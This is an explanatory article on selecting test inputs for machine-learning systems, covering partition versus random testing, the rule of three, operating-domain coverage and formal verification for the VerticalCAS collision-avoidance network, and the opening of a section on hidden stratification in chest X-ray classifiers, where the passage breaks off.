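# Choosing test inputs for machine-learning systems: equivalence classes, edge cases and inputs that expose failures

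## What test inputs are chosen for

Test input selection means choosing which inputs to run a system on to learn how well it works and where it goes wrong. Nobody can try every input, since even a program that adds two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 billion billion, and a system that takes camera images has far more. SWEBOK's *Chapter 4*, the software-testing chapter of a reference guide for engineers, treats a complete set of tests as infinite for practical purposes and says that the methods of picking a subset can differ vastly in effectiveness.

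Much of the theory of choosing test inputs dates from the 1980s and 1990s and concerns ordinary programs, in which a programmer wrote down every step. Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from training examples instead. The theory's arithmetic still applies to them, but its central idea, a group of inputs on which the system behaves alike, applies poorly.

### The terms

A postal sorting office might use two pieces of software. One prices parcels by weight from a printed tariff, which sets one price up to and including 2 kg and a higher price above that, up to 10 kg. The other is a digit recogniser, a machine-learning system that turns the handwritten postcode on an envelope into typed digits.

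A *failure* is an input on which the output is wrong by the stated criterion, such as a handwritten 7 that the recogniser returns as a 1. A *fault* is the underlying cause that several failures share, such as a training set with hardly any crossbarred sevens. Faults are harder to pin down. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, observe that programmers identify a fault by the change that removes it, and that another team might remove the same failures with a different change. They prefer to speak of a *failure region*, the set of failing inputs that one change corrects. The problem is worse for a learned system, because the usual repair is further training, which can also change the output on inputs nobody was checking.

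An *oracle* is whatever decides whether an output is right. Without one, a test can detect only crashes. The tariff can serve as the oracle for the pricing program, but the recogniser needs a clerk who looks at the envelope. The *oracle problem* is that running a system on a million inputs may take almost no effort, while judging a million outputs takes a great deal. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, thought very large random tests impractical without a mechanical oracle, and could name only special cases that have one, such as an old system awaiting replacement, or a coding and decoding scheme whose final output should equal its input. Riccio, Jahangirova and colleagues (2020), in *Testing machine learning based systems*, a survey of 70 studies, add that in complex domains even people can find it hard to define a learned system's correct behaviour.

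A *metamorphic relation* avoids part of this problem. It is a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a given way. Riccio and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 5, which should still be recognised as a 5 after a little noise is added to a few pixels. If the recogniser returns 5 before the noise and 6 after it, one of the two answers is wrong, and nobody has to look at the image to find that out. If it returns 6 both times, the check passes and the failure goes undetected.

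The *operating domain* is the set of conditions and inputs that the system should handle, here domestic envelopes with handwritten postcodes. Engineers who specify it formally call it the operational design domain, or ODD. The *operational profile* is the probability of each input, or kind of input, occurring in use. For example, nine envelopes in ten might be written in ballpoint and one in a hundred in crayon.

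An *equivalence class* is a group of inputs on which the tester expects the system to behave alike, so that testing a few members is enough. For example, parcels above 2 kg and up to 10 kg form an equivalence class if a program that prices a 3 kg parcel correctly should also price a 7 kg one correctly. *Boundary values* are the inputs at the edge of a class and just past it. With scales that read to 10 grams, 2.00 kg and 2.01 kg are boundary values. *Boundary-value analysis* adds them to the tests because programmers often make mistakes there. A programmer who types "less than 2" where the tariff has "up to and including 2" misprices parcels of exactly 2.00 kg and no others, so tests at 1 kg and 5 kg would pass. The method requires inputs that have an order, like weights or dates, and a document that specifies where the edges are.

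### Estimating failures and finding them

People test a system to estimate how often it fails in use, or to find failures so that someone can fix the causes. Hamlet and Taylor distinguish seeking confidence from seeking failure. Frankl and colleagues call the two practices operational testing and debug testing.

Estimation requires a *representative sample*, one whose distribution matches the operational profile or which the tester can reweight to match it. Finding failures requires *failure-detecting inputs*, such as crayon, smudges and sevens with crossbars, which the tester picks because the system is likely to fail on them. Frankl and colleagues compare the two approaches on a single input that has probability *p* of occurring in use. An operational tester, who doesn't know whether the system fails on that input, selects it with probability *p*, so the chance of catching a failure there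 is proportional to its effect on users. A debug tester with a hunch about the input selects it far more often. If the hunch is good, the debug tester catches more failures, but the proportion of failures among tests picked on hunches need not be related to the proportion that users will meet.

Suppose a system has two classes of input. Class A makes up 90% of use, and the system fails on 1% of those inputs. Class B makes up the other 10%, and the system fails on 20% of them. The tester can run only 20 tests.

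If a tester draws all 20 tests at random from real use, each test has a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029 of failing. The probability that all 20 pass is 0.971²⁰, or 0.555, so the chance of at least one failure is about 0.44. If the tester instead puts 10 tests in each class, the probability that all pass is 0.99¹⁰ × 0.80¹⁰, or about 0.10, and the chance of seeing a failure doubles to 0.90. Splitting the tests 18 to 2, in proportion to use, gives a chance of 0.47.

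If the system instead fails on 3% of class A and never on class B, the overall failure rate falls only slightly, from 2.9% to 2.7%, but the ranking reverses.

| Allocation of the 20 tests | Chance of seeing a failure: A fails 1%, B fails 20% | Chance of seeing a failure: A fails 3%, B never fails |
|---|---|---|
| At random from use | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 18 in A, 2 in B | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 10 in A, 10 in B | 0.90 | 0.26 |

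Splitting the tests equally relies on a guess that the rare class has the higher failure rate. A tester who relied on that guess entirely could put all 20 tests in B, which would give a 0.99 chance of finding a failure in the first case and no chance in the second.

The equal split also biases the estimate of the failure rate. In the first case it finds 2.1 failures in 20 tests on average, a raw rate of 10.5%, when the true rate in use is 2.9%. In the second case the raw rate is too low, at 1.5% against a true 2.7%. A tester who knows that the classes make up 90% and 10% of use can remove the bias by reweighting the two class rates. Random sampling gives an unbiased estimate, but it is of little practical use with only 20 tests. In the first case more than half of all such samples contain no failure, and the smallest rate above zero that 20 tests can show is 5%.

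### Partition testing against random testing

Splitting the operating domain into classes and testing each one is called *partition testing*. It uses what the tester knows about the program, which random sampling ignores. In the 1970s and early 1980s, many writers on testing regarded random sampling as the worst method. Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, compared the two in simulations. They generated 25 or 50 classes and gave each a random share of use. They made the classes nearly pure by giving each a 2% chance that the program would fail on more than 98% of its inputs, and otherwise having it fail on fewer than 4.9%. Partition testing got one test per class, and random testing got the same total. Partition testing did slightly better, but 32 random tests matched 25 partition tests. Random sampling is therefore more efficient if working out the classes takes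 more effort than running seven extra tests.

Hamlet and Taylor found this counterintuitive and looked for the assumption responsible. They varied the number of classes, the tests per class, the share of bad classes and the classes' *homogeneity*, the extent to which a class's members either all succeed or all fail. Partition testing stayed ahead in these experiments, but random sampling was always at least 80% as effective. When they made the failure-prone classes rare in use, like class B in the first case above, that figure fell as low as 77%. Homogeneity mattered less than people had supposed. In an experiment designed to bring out its effect, low homogeneity reduced partition testing's effectiveness by at most 22%.

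From this they concluded that partition testing gets its advantage from putting extra tests where failures are likely, and that dividing inputs into neat classes without such information adds little. They proposed "suspicion testing", which gives more tests to routines that the least experienced programmer wrote, that have a history of trouble, or that make a designer uneasy. Their evidence comes from invented programs, and they concede that the average failure rate in the Duran and Ntafos set-up, about 4%, is much higher than anyone should expect in released software. However, *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998), a comparison published at Bell Labs, defends the usefulness of partition testing and calls some of the earlier conclusions about its inefficiency incorrect.

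Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, used algebra instead of simulation. Partition testing does well when at least one class has a high density of failures. When the failures sit in classes that get too few tests, it can do many times worse than random sampling. Most of their exact conditions involve the failure rates of the classes, which testers don't know beforehand, but one condition requires only that all classes have the same size and get the same number of tests. Partition testing is then at least as likely as random sampling to find a failure, and exactly as likely when the failures are spread evenly over the classes. Classes of 90% and 10% don't meet this condition, which is why splitting the tests equally between them could do worse than random sampling.

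T.Y. Chen and Y.T. Yu extended the result to classes of different sizes. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) brings the results together. If each class gets tests in proportion to its size, partition testing does no worse than random sampling, wherever the failures lie. In 2000 Chen and Yu also proved the converse, that every other allocation does worse than random sampling for some placement of the failures.

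The first half has a short proof. The probability that one random test passes is the arithmetic mean of the classes' pass rates, weighted by class size, and the probability that *n* random tests all pass is the *n*th power of that mean. Under proportional allocation, the probability that all *n* tests pass is the *n*th power of the geometric mean of the same rates, with the same weights. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, so the tests are never more likely to all pass under proportional allocation than under random sampling. In the first case above, the geometric mean is 0.969 and the arithmetic mean is 0.971, so the probability that 20 tests all pass is 0.534 under proportional allocation and 0.555 under random sampling.

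The theorem rests on several conditions:

- The classes do not overlap, and together they cover the whole domain.
- Both methods use the same total number of tests.
- The tester draws independently, with replacement, and uniformly within each class.
- The proportional numbers come out whole, as 18 and 2 do here.

"Size" in this theory means the number of inputs in a class, with each input equally likely. The algebra is the same if size means share of use, as in the example, and the tester draws inputs within each class according to the operational profile. When the number of tests per class does not come out whole, Chen and colleagues suggest giving every class one test, then giving each further test to the class with the fewest tests relative to its size. The strict guarantee no longer holds, but the loss is normally small.

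The guarantee brings only a small gain in detection, 0.47 against 0.44 in the first case and a difference in the fourth decimal place in the second. Chen and colleagues report a trial on published programs with planted errors, in which the finest-grained version of the method beat random sampling by 7.5% on average and by 27% at best. Simeon Ntafos, co-author of the 1984 simulations, objected in 1998 that proportional allocation forces a stronger method to imitate a weaker one. Chen and colleagues replied that they had called it the safe allocation for a tester who knows nothing about where the failures are, never the best one. They also pointed out that if every class gets at least one test, the probability of detecting a failure is at least as high as the highest failure rate of any class, which random sampling does not guarantee.

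So Ntafos has a point about the size of the gain, but the theorem still shows that a tester needs a reason to depart from proportional allocation. The tester might suspect a particular class, or failures in some classes might cost more than in others. Chen and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Tsoukalas and others that, when no test fails, the best allocation is proportional to each class's share of use multiplied by the cost of a failure there. If a failure in class B cost nine times as much as one in class A, the 10-and-10 split would be exactly right.

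In all these comparisons, a sample's score is its chance of revealing at least one failure. Frankl and colleagues instead scored it by how reliable the system is after repair. In the case of a single failure region, each user run hits the region with probability *q* and each debug test hits it with probability *d*. If the tester notices every failure and repairs it properly, the expected failure probability after *T* tests is *q*(1 − *d*)ᵀ for debug testing and *q*(1 − *q*)ᵀ for operational testing, which draws its tests from real use. With *q* at 1%, *d* at 5% and 100 tests, these come to about 0.006% and 0.37%. Debug testing gives the lower expected failure probability whenever *d* is larger than *q*.

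When there are several failure regions, the method that finds more failures can produce the less reliable system, because a debug tester may fix a dozen failures that users would hardly ever have met and miss one that they meet every day. When failures in use are already extremely rare, operational tests will almost never hit one. Debug testing is then the only way to improve reliability further, although it cannot demonstrate the improvement.

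### What a run without failures supports

If a system fails at rate θ, then *n* independent random tests all pass with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this probability equal to 0.05 and solving for θ gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is the upper bound on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, when no test fails. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/*n*, an approximation known as the *rule of three*. It gives a bound of 1% for 300 tests without a failure and 15% for 20, where the exact formula gives 14%.

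The rule is well known in drug safety, where a trial may show no case of some side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. The 3 in the rule changes with the level of confidence and is about 4.6 for 99%. At 99% confidence, Hamlet and Taylor needed about 4.6 million tests without a failure to support a failure rate below one in a million. They calculated that one such test in each of 100 well-chosen classes supports a figure of only about 1 in 25, and choosing the classes more cleverly does not make up the difference.

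The rule assumes that the tester drew the inputs independently from the operational profile, which is often the hardest condition to meet. A new product has no users to observe, usage shifts over time, and, as Chen and colleagues note, different customers may use the same software in different ways. The system must also stay the same throughout, because passes recorded before a repair or retraining belong to a different system. The oracle must detect every failure, since a missed failure counts as a pass. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the rule for samples above 30 and also raises the question of how thoroughly anyone looked for the event.

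A tester who applies the rule to the wrong kind of sample can be overconfident, as in the second case from the table, where the true failure rate is 2.7%. After 112 tests without a failure, the tester would conclude that the rate is below 3/112, or 2.68%, which is false. If the tests are drawn at random from use, a clean run of that length happens 4.7% of the time, within the rule's 5% limit. If the tester splits them evenly between the two classes, it happens 18% of the time, so the confidence is 82% rather than the 95% the tester assumes.

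### Where the classes come from

A tester can get the classes for the parcel program from its specification or its code. The specification is the tariff, and each line of it gives a range of weights. In the code, every "if" splits the inputs between two branches, so a tester can check that at least one input has gone down each branch.

The digit recogniser offers neither. Its code, as Riccio and colleagues explain, is usually a plain sequence of calls to library functions, so the first envelope tested brings code coverage to its maximum. The recogniser tells a 7 from a 1 using numerical weights produced by training, which people find very hard to interpret. Handwriting also has no equivalent of the tariff. People train recognisers from examples largely because nobody can write down a complete rule for what makes a stroke a 7, and without such a rule the tester has no edges on which to place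 boundary values. Riccio and colleagues also describe the set of valid inputs as ambiguous, with blurred borders. At some point a badly smudged 7 stops being a digit that the system ought to read, but two clerks may not agree on where that point is.

Testers can still make classes out of properties that people recognise, such as whether a seven is written in ballpoint or crayon, or whether it has a crossbar. The proportional sampling theorem applies to these classes because it doesn't require the members of a class to behave alike. However, they may not be equivalence classes. When a programmer writes one branch for all parcels between 2 and 10 kg, testers have a reason to let one parcel stand for the rest. With a trained network, they have no such reason to assume that all crayon sevens are treated the same, and if they aren't, a good average result for the class can hide failures. Retraining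 on the same data may also change the network's behaviour, so classes that suited one version of the recogniser may not suit the next.

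## Aircraft collision avoidance: dividing the operating domain into classes

Classes with clear boundaries are easier to define for aircraft collision avoidance than for handwriting recognition. A collision-avoidance network takes heights, speeds and times as inputs, which have units, an order and physical limits. A tester can divide each range into intervals, combine the intervals into classes and count how many classes the tests cover. Collision avoidance should therefore be among the learned systems best suited to dividing the operating domain.

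### The network and its operating domain

Airliners carry the Traffic Collision Avoidance System II, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers are developing a family of successors, ACAS X, whose logic consists of large lookup tables. Researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce such tables in less memory. VerticalCAS, an experimental network of this kind, handles only vertical movement. It takes in five quantities and outputs an advisory, such as "climb", "strong descent" or "clear of conflict".

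Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, use VerticalCAS to demonstrate a method of checking whether test data cover an operating domain. The authors work at the German Aerospace Center. They give each input a range and cut it into bins:

| Input | Range | Bins in the full grid | Bins in the reduced grid |
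|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude of the other aircraft relative to one's own | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Vertical rate of the other aircraft (the "intruder") | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | nine values | 9 | 1 |

The previous advisory is there for consistency, so that the advice does not flip between "climb" and "descend" from one second to the next.

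The first two columns are a small ODD specification, a list of parameters with the range in which the system must work. A fuller one would also cover conditions such as weather. Every coverage figure depends on the chosen limits. A companion study of the same network by the same group uses limits of ±2,800 feet and 40 seconds. Both studies describe their numbers as illustrations of a process, so their percentages apply to those particular limits and are not an evaluation of VerticalCAS.

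Outputs are comparatively easy to judge here. A simulation shows whether two aircraft came within 100 feet of each other vertically, the study's threshold for a near mid-air collision. If a network imitates a lookup table, the tester can also check its advisory against the table. Because these checks can be automated, the remaining difficulty is choosing the inputs.

### What the European regulator asks of test data

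The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, set out its expectations in a concept paper on machine-learning applications, whose Issue 02 dates from March 2024. The paper lists objectives and, for each, "anticipated means of compliance", ways of meeting the objective that the agency expects to accept. Three of the objectives bear on the choice of test inputs:

- DM-07 asks developers to verify their data, including its completeness and representativeness. For completeness, EASA suggests cutting the input space into hypercubes, which are boxes in as many dimensions as there are parameters, and counting the data points in each. For representativeness, developers should check that the data are an independent sample from the right distribution.
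- DM-08 asks for a final check that the test data cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness".
- LM-16 asks developers to confirm that they have finished verifying the trained model, which includes evaluating its performance on all pairs of ODD parameters.

EASA does not specify a number for the necessary level. It expects a case-by-case assessment with several methods and a good deal of expert judgement, a view it takes from a research project it commissioned. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) reports on that project, which tried out methods on three aviation systems, including the drone version of ACAS X. No method measured completeness or representativeness directly, and all of them needed an expert to interpret the results.

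In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. In June 2026 it published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that run with little or no human supervision. EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August. In a September 2026 paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still described both documents as proposed, so Issue 02 is the latest final version.

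Stefani and colleagues read the guidance strictly. They take completeness to mean that tests have reached every relevant combination of bins at least once, including rare ones.

### From 55 million combinations to 76,416

The method of Stefani and colleagues has five steps, most of which try to shrink the number of combinations before anyone counts them.

*Parameter grouping* merges parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of rain or snow. Merging can hide distinctions that matter for safety, so the recommended check is to split merged ranges again temporarily and see whether any new dangerous behaviour appears. No parameters were merged in the VerticalCAS study because it had only five inputs.

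*Dependency analysis* distinguishes between relationships that follow from physics and those that the developer can only estimate from data. The tester can drop combinations that are physically impossible. But if every combination is required, the tester must still include those that are merely rare in the data, unless the certification authority agrees to an exception.

*Constraint definition* turns the physical relationships into limits. The main limit for VerticalCAS concerns altitude. Suppose the intruder flies level and one's own aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53.3 feet per second. In τ seconds it can close a gap of at most 53.3τ feet. A near mid-air collision requires a gap of 100 feet or less at closest approach, so the present gap matters only if it is no larger than

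*h*ₘₐₓ(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet.

With 10 seconds to go, the limit is 633 feet. At about 26 seconds it reaches 1,500 feet, the edge of the operating domain, so no altitude is excluded at longer times. Another constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically, with one below the other and descending, or above it and climbing.

*Discretisation* divides what remains into bins. The paper recommends narrower bins where a parameter matters more for safety, but its demonstration uses constant widths. Each altitude bin spans 30 feet, somewhat less than the height of an Airbus A320. Each vertical-rate bin spans 200 feet per minute, and each time bin lasts one second.

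*Coverage testing* divides the number of combinations that contain at least one data point by the number that remain after the constraints are applied. The data are complete only if this ratio is 1. Otherwise, the procedure lists the missing combinations. The developer turns these into new scenarios, runs them and calculates the ratio again.

The full grid has 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 combinations. Stefani and colleagues first collapse the intruder's vertical rate and the previous advisory to one bin each, which leaves 192,000. They argue that the previous advisory does not describe the geometry of an encounter, and the intruders in their simulations all flew level. The two constraints then reduce this to 76,416.

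That last figure follows from the bin counts. Of the 6,000 pairs of altitude and time bins, 4,776 have a midpoint inside the altitude limit. For each of these pairs, 16 of the 32 vertical-rate bins contain rates that bring the aircraft closer together, so the total is 4,776 × 16 = 76,416.

The authors used 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier simulations, which were not designed for coverage. The rows reached 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations (3.36%), but the constraints discard more than two thirds of those. Of the 76,416 combinations that the constraints allow, the rows reached only 2,001 (2.62%), so the list of missing combinations has 74,415 entries.

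### Weaknesses in the reduction

The study's abstract reports a reduction of roughly 60%, from 192,000 combinations to 76,416. Collapsing two inputs had already shrunk the grid by a factor of 288, but the case for that step is much weaker than the case for the altitude limit, because the network uses both inputs and either can change its output. For example, two encounters with identical geometry may produce different advisories if the pilot in one of them was already following an instruction to climb. Even if every one of the 6,455 combinations had occurred with all nine previous advisories, the data would have covered only 58,095 combinations of the full grid, about 0.1%.

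Fixing the intruder's vertical rate also affects the altitude limit. If each aircraft moves towards the other at 3,200 feet per minute, they close 1,067 feet in 10 seconds, but the limit at that point excludes any gap above 633 feet. According to the paper, the formula should use the sum of both rates if the intruder can manoeuvre. The result for 76,416 combinations therefore applies to level intruders, although the stated operating domain includes intruders that climb and descend.

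The rule about aircraft moving apart discards some safety-relevant combinations, although Stefani and colleagues call their reduction conservative and say that it discards none. Suppose one's own aircraft is 50 feet below the intruder and descending at 300 feet per minute, with 5 seconds to closest approach. It will gain 25 feet of separation and pass at 75 feet, which is a near mid-air collision by the study's own threshold. By a count of bin midpoints, about 470 of the discarded combinations end this way if neither aircraft changes course. The rule also assumes that the network gives sensible advice. If the network told that descending aircraft to climb, it would create a danger in a region that the tester no longer has to check. These 470 combinations are a tiny part of the grid and would be easy to put back, and they are among the most important to test.

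A more basic limit, which the authors acknowledge, is that the coverage ratio depends only on the inputs. A network that answered "climb" to every input would have the same 2.62%. They borrow an explanation from Jeffrey Voas's work on ordinary software, in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the code corrupts the program's internal state, and the corruption reaches the output. Reaching a bin corresponds at most to the first condition.

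Even with an oracle, one correct advisory in a bin does not establish that the whole bin is safe. Like the crayon sevens, the encounters in a bin may not form an equivalence class, because the boundary between "climb" and "descend" can run through a bin that is 30 feet high and one second long. A tester who found both right and wrong advisories in a bin could split it further, but finding both takes more than one test per bin.

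How much time the reduction saves depends on what each test involves. Networks of this family have only a few hundred neurons, so an ordinary computer can run one on all 55 million bin midpoints in minutes. Reducing the grid is useful when each test is a whole simulated flight. It would matter far more for an ODD with dozens of parameters. The authors expect their grouping step to account for much of the reduction there, but they haven't yet tried the method at that scale.

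### Whether the data resemble real encounters

A complete grid gives every combination the same weight, however rarely it occurs in flight. The grid can expose failures in unusual combinations, but its raw failure rate has the same bias as the 10-and-10 split between common and rare classes. EASA asks for representativeness so that the data reflect how often each combination occurs in flight. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) examines representativeness with 1.97 million rows from simulations of VerticalCAS and its horizontal counterpart.

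For each parameter, they compare the share of rows in each bin with a target share. They would ideally take the target from real traffic data, and otherwise from reference simulations, a physical argument or expert judgement, in that order. For this demonstration they relied on expert judgement and engineering assumptions. They assumed a normal distribution for relative altitude and for the aircraft's own vertical rate, and a uniform distribution for the time to closest approach.

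EASA names the chi-squared test as one suitable check. It adds up, over all bins, the squared difference between the observed and expected counts, divided by the expected count:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected.

With 100 bins, χ² averages about 99 when the data come from the target distribution, and the test rejects the data at the usual 5% level if χ² exceeds about 123. Suppose the target is uniform, and half the bins hold 1% too many rows while the other half hold 1% too few. This deviation is too small to matter to an engineer, but it adds 0.0001 to χ² for every row in the sample. That comes to 1 with 10,000 rows, so the data will usually pass, but 197 with 1.97 million rows, so the data will almost certainly fail. The test is designed to detect any difference, whereas developers need to know whether the difference is large. Stefani and colleagues had this problem with the time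 to closest approach, whose distribution was almost perfectly flat but was rejected for every number of bins they tried.

Another reason to distrust the test here is that it assumes independent draws, while many of these rows are successive moments of the same simulated flight. The recording method also produces the flat distribution of time to closest approach. In an undisturbed encounter, this time falls by one second every second, so recording at a fixed rate makes its distribution uniform even if the encounters barely differ from one another.

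The authors replaced the test with two measures of the size of a difference. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is

D = Σ *P* log(*P*/*Q*),

where *P* is the target share of a bin and *Q* the observed share. It is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows quickly when a bin that should be full is nearly empty. If a bin should hold 1% of the data and holds half that, it contributes about 0.007. If the bin is completely empty, the formula gives infinity, so the authors pretend that it holds one millionth of the data, and its contribution becomes about 0.09. That exceeds 0.05, which is their limit for an "excellent" total over all bins. A result of 0.5 or more is a "fail".

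Cramér's V adjusts χ² to remove the effect of sample size. For this comparison, the authors give it as V = √(χ²/*n*), where *n* is the number of rows. In the example with deviations of 1%, V is about 0.01, ignoring random variation. The authors rate anything below 0.1 as excellent, 0.1 to 0.2 as good and 0.4 or more as a fail. EASA prescribes no thresholds for either measure.

| VerticalCAS parameter | Bins with at least one row | Kullback-Leibler divergence | Cramér's V |
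|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | 89.65% | 1.0382 (fail) | 0.1682 (good) |
| Own vertical rate | 64.35% | 1.5507 (fail) | 0.2357 (moderate) |
| Time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |

The altitude data cover most of the range, but in the wrong proportions. Most rows lie within 500 feet of zero, while the assumed distribution spreads out towards ±2,800 feet. A few stray rows are enough for most of the outer bins to count as covered, so bin coverage is high, but these bins hold far less data than the target requires. The divergence is sensitive to this shortfall. Stefani and colleagues attribute the milder result from Cramér's V to how it is constructed, since empty bins inflate the divergence but not V. They recommend using both measures.

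However, the published values of V don't fit the published formula. Half of V is an upper limit on the share of rows that would have to move to another bin to match the target, so a V of 0.1682 for altitude would mean that at most 8.4% of the rows are out of place. That is hard to reconcile with altitude data concentrated in the middle 1,000 feet of a broad target distribution 5,600 feet wide. For time, with at most 1.97 million rows, a V of 0.0013 implies a χ² of about 3, which would pass the test easily, yet the authors report that the test overwhelmingly rejected these data.

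A likely cause is an extra division. In their discussion, the authors describe V as adjusted for the degrees of freedom as well as for sample size, and with 100 bins that would make it about ten times smaller than their formula does. One of the horizontal system's parameters, the distance to the intruder, fits this explanation. For small deviations the divergence is roughly V²/2, so its divergence of 0.0236 implies a V of about 0.22, and the published figure is 0.0212. If the same correction applies to altitude, its V is about 1.7 and it fails on both measures. The apparent disagreement between them would then be an artefact. (The coverage figure of 89.65% is also odd, because 100 bins can only give whole percentages.)

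Altitude fails the paper's own criterion in any case, because some of its bins are empty and every bin must contain data before either measure counts. The choice of target distribution is a harder problem. According to the paper, the results are poor partly because the target is a broad normal distribution, while realistic encounters concentrate near small relative altitudes. The target is a guess about the operational profile, so distance from it is weak evidence about the profile itself. Only records of real traffic would improve that evidence.

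Checking one parameter at a time also leaves combinations untested. Altitudes and vertical rates could each have the right distribution even if the data never combine a large gap with a fast approach. The completeness check covers combinations but ignores how often each one occurs, so a common combination could be badly underrepresented without either check detecting it.

### Covering pairs instead of every combination

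Each new parameter multiplies the number of combinations by its number of bins. Ten parameters with ten bins each have 10 billion combinations, and twenty have 10²⁰. *Combinatorial coverage* is a weaker requirement than testing them all. A *t-way* test set contains, for every set of *t* parameters, each combination of their bins at least once. With *t* = 2 this is pairwise coverage, which LM-16 appears to call for.

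The saving arises because each test covers several pairs at once. The grid with altitude, own vertical rate and time has 100, 32 and 60 bins respectively. This gives 100 × 32 = 3,200 pairs of altitude and rate, 6,000 pairs of altitude and time, and 1,920 pairs of rate and time, or 11,120 in total. Each test contains exactly one pair of altitude and time, so covering them all takes at least 6,000 tests. A tester can achieve this minimum by running every pair of altitude and time once while stepping the vertical rate through its 32 bins in rotation, which also covers all the remaining pairs. Covering every combination of the three variables would take 192,000 tests.

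Pairwise coverage can also restore the two inputs that Stefani and colleagues collapsed, the intruder's vertical rate and the previous advisory. With all five inputs, the number of pairs rises only to 19,280, and 6,000 carefully arranged tests can still cover them because each test can also include values for the two restored inputs. If we ignore the physical constraints, this is less than a twelfth of the 76,416 combinations in the reduced grid, and the tests vary every input to the network.

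Pairwise tests may miss failures that depend on three conditions together, which are common in collision avoidance. Suppose the network mishandles an aircraft that is 1,000 feet below an intruder, climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and 20 seconds from closest approach, when it will be at the intruder's altitude. A pairwise set must include each pair of these values, but it may do so in three separate encounters, none of which comes near a collision. Altitude, vertical rate and time jointly determine whether two aircraft will meet, so a tester would want at least three-way coverage of these inputs. That brings the minimum back to 192,000 tests, less any combinations that are physically impossible.

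Pairwise coverage therefore suits an ODD with many parameters that mostly act separately or in pairs, such as runway type, cloud and time of day. A sensible compromise for VerticalCAS would be to cover every combination of the three geometric inputs and cover the others in pairs. Adaptive stress testing uses an algorithm to steer simulations towards collisions instead of covering a list of cases.

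### Proving a property over a whole region

All these methods test individual inputs and rely on assumptions about the inputs between them. *Formal verification* analyzes the network mathematically to determine whether any input in a region leads to a forbidden output. The result is either a proof that no such input exists or an example of one.

Guy Katz and colleagues made this practical for networks of this kind in 2017 with the program Reluplex. They applied it to an experimental version of ACAS Xu, the member of the family for drones, which consisted of 45 networks with 300 hidden neurons each. Every hidden neuron has two states: it outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which are easy to solve, but 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of states.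 Reluplex starts without fixing the states, searches for a solution with an extended version of the simplex method from linear programming, and handles a neuron's two states separately only when it has to.

Katz and colleagues proved that the networks they examined never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Their program also found an input that violated another property they checked. Some proofs took hours, and some attempts ran out of time. Later programs, such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN, are much faster, and the ACAS Xu networks are now a standard benchmark in an annual competition for such tools.

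Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer combined verification with bins in 2019, on networks that included VerticalCAS. They divided the possible encounters into small cells and used verification tools to work out which advisories the network could give anywhere in each cell. From these advisories, they calculated every way an encounter could unfold. They could prove the systems safe under their assumptions about how aircraft respond, but they found potentially unsafe encounters when they loosened those assumptions. Unlike the bins in the coverage study, these cells can be shown to be equivalence classes for the network's output. If the tool proves that only one advisory is possible throughout a cell, a single test in that cell can stand for all the others.

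In 2024 EASA called formal methods promising but said they appeared "limited to local evaluations", meaning small neighbourhoods around individual inputs. That is fair for large image networks but too pessimistic for a network with five inputs and a few hundred neurons, since the 2017 and 2019 work covered broad regions of the operating domain. For systems of that size, there seems little reason to rely on one test per bin when a proof for the whole bin is feasible.

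A proof still needs a correct statement of what the network must never do, and its guarantee for a whole encounter is only as reliable as the model of how pilots and aircraft respond. It also doesn't provide a failure rate. If the tool finds a violation, only the operational profile can show how often aircraft meet that situation. Above all, someone must be able to define the region in numbers. A solver can search every relative altitude between 300 and 330 feet, but nobody has a formula that covers every legible seven with a crossbar.

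## Chest X-ray classifiers: failures hidden inside a class

A tester can divide altitude and time into ranges, but a chest X-ray has about a million pixels, and no range of pixel values corresponds to a disease. Testers of medical classifiers therefore usually base their classes on diagnoses. They collect films that show a condition and films that don't, and report how well the classifier tells them apart. However, one diagnosis can cover groups of patients whose films look quite different, and the classifier may do well on one group and badly on another. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues call this problem *hidden stratification* in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020).

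### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

A *pneumothorax* is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. If an X-ray shows a drain, doctors have already diagnosed and treated the patient. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, so a classifier is most useful on X-rays without a drain.

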